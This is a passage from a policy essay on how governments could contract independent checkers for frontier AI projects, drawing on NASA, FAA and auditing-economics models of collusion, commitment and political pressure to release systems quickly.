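Barring the checker from building, giving it a separate budget and requiring written reasons for skipping a check could all transfer to AI with little change. NASA's experience suggests that the budget should run for several years and be large enough to cover every system the project plans to release. Otherwise a shortage of money could help a developer as much as a lenient report would. An official who releases an unchecked model should have to sign a statement explaining why and send it to someone outside the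 project.

The checkers in these industries also had detailed written requirements. A NASA checker can compare code with what the designers said it must do, and an aircraft engineer can consult decades of safety rules. Brundage and colleagues say the standards for outside assessments of AI are still in their early stages. Even mature standards were weakest where the technology was new. The inspector general found, for example, that the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover adding new technology to an old aircraft design. Much of what matters in frontier AI is new, so a contract that only requires the checker to confirm compliance would leave out the most important questions.

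Aircraft also change slowly. The FAA took about five years to certify the MAX, whereas an AI developer may release several models in one year and adjust them between releases. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. The government could apply this through the developer's contract, by requiring the developer to report every significant change and wait for the checker to rerun the relevant tests. But a checker can copy an AI model and run thousands of tests on it without risking an aircraft or a satellite.

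The shortage of trained people will be harder to overcome. Aerospace has more than 4,000 employees, over 80 times as many as METR. Many of Aerospace's first engineers came from the TRW subsidiary that had done the work before, so the Air Force did not have to train a staff from scratch. A government could similarly found a non-profit around the staff of existing evaluators, though these people would bring their shared funders and outlook with them.

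It could also employ more of the checkers itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues found in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing in dangerous, concentrated industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. They did not measure whether this made those industries safer. The MAX case shows that an agency with a large formal role can still provide little oversight if it has too few experts to question what the company tells it.

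A new AI checker would also lack the job security that Aerospace has built up. The Space Force will need rocket reviews for as long as it launches satellites, so it has good reason to keep Aerospace even after an unwelcome finding. A non-profit founded for a single AI project might have no other customer, and the officials who decide on its next contract may have promised a launch date for the AI.

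## What if the government does not want to hear bad news?

The contracts in earlier sections assume that the government wants to know about faults and keeps its promises, but neither is certain. By the time the checker reports, the government has paid for most of the system, and officials may have told the public when it will be ready. They may then prefer to release the system even if the checker finds a fault. If the developer and the checker expect this, it will affect their work long before there is anything to report.

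### Promises that become inconvenient

In the worked example, the government promises the checker $70 million for proving a fault that would cost the developer $100 million. Once officials have the proof, they gain nothing more from that review by paying, so they may argue that the fault was too minor to count. They may also want to spare the developer its loss, because a delay hurts them too.

Fairly small doubts about these promises can make the contract fail. If the checker sees a one-in-four chance that the government will refuse to pay, the reward is worth only $52.5 million to it on average, and the developer can again afford to pay it not to search. Promising $93 million would make up the difference, but would also give the government more reason to refuse. In the earlier example, the developer benefits from taking care only when a proven fault costs it at least $80 million, so it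 will stop taking care if it sees more than a one-in-five chance of a full waiver.

The government may also skip checks that it promised to make. *Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) models a principal that cannot bind itself to audit, so the contract has to give it a reason to audit as well as giving the agent a reason to comply. Suppose the developer must do safety work that costs $8 million. A follow-up audit costs the government $10 million, always reveals whether the developer skipped the work, and brings in a $50 million penalty if it did. A government that could bind itself to auditing one developer in six would get full compliance, because the average penalty for skipping the work would be $8.3 million. But if everyone complies, the audits find nothing. Officials will be tempted to stop, and developers who expect this will start skipping the work. Audits recover their cost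 only if at least one developer in five skips the work (0.2 × $50 million = $10 million).

*Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment* (Khalil and Lawarrée, 2006) adds an auditor who can collude. The example is simpler than the paper's model, but it shows why collusion makes things worse. The government must now reward the auditor for turning down bribes, and the reward comes out of the penalty. With k at 0.4, the auditor receives $20 million and the government keeps $30 million, so audits are worthwhile only if at least a third of developers skip the work. If side payments lose no value (k = 1), the auditor receives the whole $50 million, as in the "bounty-hunter" scheme described earlier, and the government never gains by sending an auditor, however heavy the penalty.

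In Khalil and Lawarrée's model too, heavy penalties cannot make up for an auditor who is easily compromised. They derive from this a demand for independent external auditors and a justification for penalising chief executives when audit fraud occurs. A government that feared the fault itself would have another reason to audit, because proof would let it stop a dangerous release, but that reason does not apply if the government means to release the system anyway.

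A supplier may doubt even an honest government's promise to pay. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, considers an agency that promises to pay a supplier but can break its promise after delivery and accept a legal penalty. Penalties vary between agencies, and only the agency knows how heavy its own would be. An agency that expects to break its promise can copy any generous offer, so a generous offer does not show that the agency will pay. Li finds that every agency ends up with the terms that the least reliable one could have offered.

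His main example is a borrower who forfeits property if she does not repay. If everyone can see that the property is worth 0.75 units, she can credibly promise 50 per cent interest, and the investor lends 0.5 units. If it is worth 0.24, she can credibly promise only 20 per cent, and the investor lends 0.2. When the investor cannot tell which borrower he faces, he lends 0.2 to either one.

For a public AI project, this supports setting aside the checker's reward before the review starts, in an account that officials do not control. A trustee could pay it as soon as a separate team reproduces the fault. But Li's model covers only a single deal. A government that repeatedly hires the same few evaluators may keep its word to protect its reputation.

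### A developer the government cannot replace

Threats to end the developer's contract are especially hard to believe if only one company can finish the system. Suppose finding a new developer would cost the government $3 billion and delay the system by a year. The government will probably keep a developer it catches hiding a fault unless the fault threatened more than $3 billion of harm.

This also raises the reward needed for honest checking. In the earlier example, random visits to one system in five, with a $250 million loss for a hidden fault, reduced D to $50 million and the reward for reporting to $20 million. If $150 million of that loss is profit on future contracts, a developer that knows the government cannot do without it expects to lose only $100 million. D is then 100 − (0.2 × 100) = $80 million, and the reward has to be $32 million.

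The government could choose penalties it would be willing to impose, such as withholding part of the fee. It could also acquire the right to use the model and its training records, so that another company could take over. That company would still lack the original engineers' knowledge, so the government might have to pay a second developer to stay ready. That would be expensive and would give more people access to the technology. Similarly, the government can hardly threaten to exclude a checker from future work if nobody else can do the reviews.

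### When officials put speed first

A government in an AI race may not want to impose penalties or delays. In January 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, issued three memorandums that Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes as an agenda for moving at wartime speed. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He reasoned that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. The strategy also calls for the military to build on its lead over adversaries, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

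Hegseth also named testing as one of the obstacles. He said that barriers to "test and evaluation", data sharing and contracting now counted as operational risks, and that the department was "blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He ordered his AI office to measure how fast the department deploys AI in its leading projects and to report at least monthly. Officials whose results appear in these reports have a reason to dislike a checker that causes delays.

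President Trump gave similar reasons when the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but worried about losing America's lead over China, and argued that winning would help address the risks. Later that month he promised never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, The Korea Times, 2026).

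Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks wrote that a company frightened by its unreleased models can slow down without anyone's permission, and that calls for regulation may be an attempt by established firms to hold back newer rivals. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes him as saying that the companies face huge liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. These are serious points, since a rival's lead could be dangerous in itself and large companies do sometimes benefit from rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow.

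These statements show that senior officials weigh safety against other aims, and that some treat testing as a source of delay. But none of the officials asks a checker to hide anything. A military that wants AI quickly still has good reason to learn that a system fails in combat, and the administration has since welcomed outside auditors in the White House Accord.

A checker that works for officials who do not want bad news may stay quiet even if the developer offers it nothing. Suppose renewing its contract is worth $20 million in profit, and a report that delays a launch halves its chance of renewal. The report then costs the checker $10 million on average, so the reward for reporting would have to rise from $70 million to $80 million. A government that punishes bad news is unlikely to offer either amount. The checker's silence might look like collusion with the developer, even though the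 pressure came from the government that hired it.

Secrecy makes this easier to hide. If the project is classified, the public may never learn that a review took place. The protected channel described earlier lets employees report to a government official with a security clearance, but that official may be just as keen to launch. Secrecy also has legitimate uses, since a detailed account of how to make a model misbehave could help an attacker.

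### Several governments, several aims

In a joint international project, the governments might want different things from the checker. The government hosting the developer has jobs and tax revenue at stake, and may offer the checker national contracts in return for a mild report. If those contracts were worth $30 million to the checker, the joint project would have to raise its reward for a finding from $70 million to $100 million. Another government, whose company lost the bid, might welcome a damaging report even if it was inaccurate.

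Members may also underpay for checks that they all want. Suppose a back-check costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five governments. The total benefit is $20 million, but no government would pay for the check alone. They need to agree on the budget in advance, and if each pays a fifth, no single member can cut off all of the checker's funding.

The main advantage of involving several governments is that one may object when another prefers silence. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an encouraging example, because other authorities could act without American permission. After the second crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States, where Boeing is based, on 13 March. This order does not prove that the American regulator was protecting Boeing, since it said it was waiting for evidence, and China was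 in a trade dispute with the United States at the time.

The voting rule determines whether an objection has any effect. The table assumes that each of five governments sees the checker's full report. Each has a 40 per cent chance of wanting to act on a real fault, and a 5 per cent chance of objecting to a safe system for its own reasons.

| Governments needed to pause a release | Chance of a pause when the fault is real | Chance of a pause when the system is safe |
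|---|---|---|
| Any one | 92% | 23% |
| Any two | 66% | 2% |
| Any three | 32% | 0.1% |
| All five | 1% | Almost none |

These figures assume that the governments decide independently. If all five are racing against the same outsider and always agree, the chance of a pause for a real fault is 40 per cent under every rule, the same as with one government. The host government can also suppress a finding on its own if every member must consent before the others see it.

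A project that included the United States and China would have members with the most varied interests, but it looks unlikely. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and The Korea Times reports that Trump saw little reason to do more while the United States was ahead. Allies could agree on a joint project more easily, but they are more likely to share a rival and be in the same hurry.

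### Making bad news harder to ignore

The checker could simultaneously send its full report to several bodies, such as the project office, a national audit office and a committee of the legislature. Officials could then disagree with a finding but could not claim they had never received it. All the recipients would need security clearance, and each extra copy would increase the risk of a leak.

The contract could go further with an automatic hold, which would stop a release for 60 days whenever a second team reproduces a serious fault, unless a named official signs a written override. If officials did nothing, the faulty system would then be held instead of released. But a hold also gives the developer more to lose from a reported fault. If it adds $50 million to the cost of a reported fault, D rises to $150 million and the reward for searching and reporting rises from $70 million to $90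 million. Paying the developer's staff during the hold would reduce this effect.

Binding officials in advance also has a drawback, because they may learn something later that should change the plan. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) compares two ways of overseeing financial auditors. Under "judgment", an overseer receives a private clue about whether an audit failed and then decides how thoroughly to verify it. Under "commitment", the overseer receives no clue and fixes the level of verification before the auditor starts work. With illustrative values in the paper's formulas, an auditor catches 19 per cent of bad projects when the overseer commits in advance. When the overseer decides later, the auditor catches 15 per cent if the clue is useless and 32 per cent if it is perfect.

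Letting officials judge when to check is better than fixed rules only if they have a good enough clue about where to look, and it becomes less attractive as verification gets more expensive. Henke (2016), in *Essays on Corruption and Enforcement*, similarly finds that a principal with a strong private signal may do better by not committing to audits. For frontier AI, where tests are costly and officials often cannot tell which model needs a closer look, these results seem to favour rules fixed in advance. Both models also assume an overseer who wants the truth, and officials who don't could use their discretion as an excuse to skip checks.

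Random checks work well when the government keeps its promise to inspect, but they make that promise harder to enforce. If officials quietly cancel an inspection, outsiders may think the system wasn't selected. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, finds that a principal able to commit fully to an inspection plan inspects some agents at random, while one with limited commitment prefers fixed rules about whom to inspect. His model has no payments, so it fits a public contract only loosely. A government could check every system above a stated level of capability, or make the random selection in front of people outside the project.

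Officials can also delegate the decision. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government which cannot bind itself to a tax-audit policy can get the same result by handing the policy to a manager whose pay depends on publicly visible totals. An AI project could let an independent official decide on back-checks and judge that official by the number completed, not by the launch date. This works only if the project's leaders cannot easily dismiss the official.

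The multi-year budget suggested earlier would also prevent officials from punishing the checker at the next annual review, but it should specify what the money is for. In the model in *Frequent audits and honest audits* (Bizzotto and De Chiara, 2022), a larger budget does not always lead to more frequent audits, and a regulator with more freedom over auditors' pay may be less willing to prevent corruption. More frequent audits also require larger rewards to keep auditors honest. The government could therefore fix both the number of reviews and the reward for findings when it sets the budget.

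Secret projects could still publish how many reviews they completed, how many serious faults the checker proved and how often an official overrode a hold. The public could then see whether officials often overrode holds, without learning how to exploit a model. But people could not tell from these totals whether a checker had stopped looking for faults, because a long run of clean reports could also mean that the systems were safe.

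A legislature can demand the details in a closed session. It sometimes protects checkers from the executive, as Congress did when it funded four NASA software reviews that the president's budget had left out. But its members may want to win the same race, and The Straits Times describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation. Opposition members have the strongest reason to investigate, and they need access to the reports even when in the minority.

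### Can users and the press watch the regulator?

If a government is reluctant to act, voters and users are the last people who could hold it to account. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models users who choose whether to adopt AI systems, developers who choose whether to make them safe, and regulators who choose whether to enforce the rules. As in Bova and colleagues' model, each group copies whatever earns its members more. Enforcement costs money, and in the basic model users cannot tell which regulators enforce the rules, so regulators always do better by not enforcing them. Heavier punishments for developers do not help, because no regulator imposes them.

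One remedy is for the government to reward regulators that catch unsafe developers, but the reward dries up as developers become safer, much like the bounties discussed earlier. The other is to let users see each regulator's record and refuse AI systems overseen by a bad one. Regulators then lose funding if they do a poor job. Leaving aside payments for catching developers, enforcement is worthwhile for a regulator when

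share of users who act on its record × funding from adoption > cost of enforcement

If funding is 4 units and enforcement costs 1, more than a quarter of users have to be attentive. Unlike the reward, this incentive remains when every developer is safe.

Users need to get this information from somewhere. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate developers or regulators but also look after their own interests. When users follow their advice, their payoffs imply that investigating is worthwhile only if

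cost of investigating < chance that a guess is wrong × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong)

Suppose a commentator gains 3 units of reputation for being right and loses 1 for being wrong. If guesses are wrong half the time, investigating is worth up to 2 units. If they are wrong one time in ten, it is worth only 0.4, and the commentator may do better by repeating the official line. A dangerous system could therefore go unnoticed if most earlier ones had been safe.

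Balabanova and colleagues also had language models play the four roles, with OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. Each game lasted one round, and the players could not talk to each other. The results show how these language models respond to the incentives, and newspapers or governments may respond differently. Neither study uses data from real regulators. The version of the first model in which users respond to a regulator's record assumes that the record is already public.

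Public pressure on a lax checker may fail when the AI project belongs to the government. The system's main user could be the government itself, which would have to refuse its own system to punish the checker. Journalists would find a classified review difficult and expensive to investigate, and sources inside the project could lose their jobs or face prosecution. Public pressure might work better if the government also offered the system to hospitals, schools or allied countries, since they could decline to use it until they had seen the checker's record.
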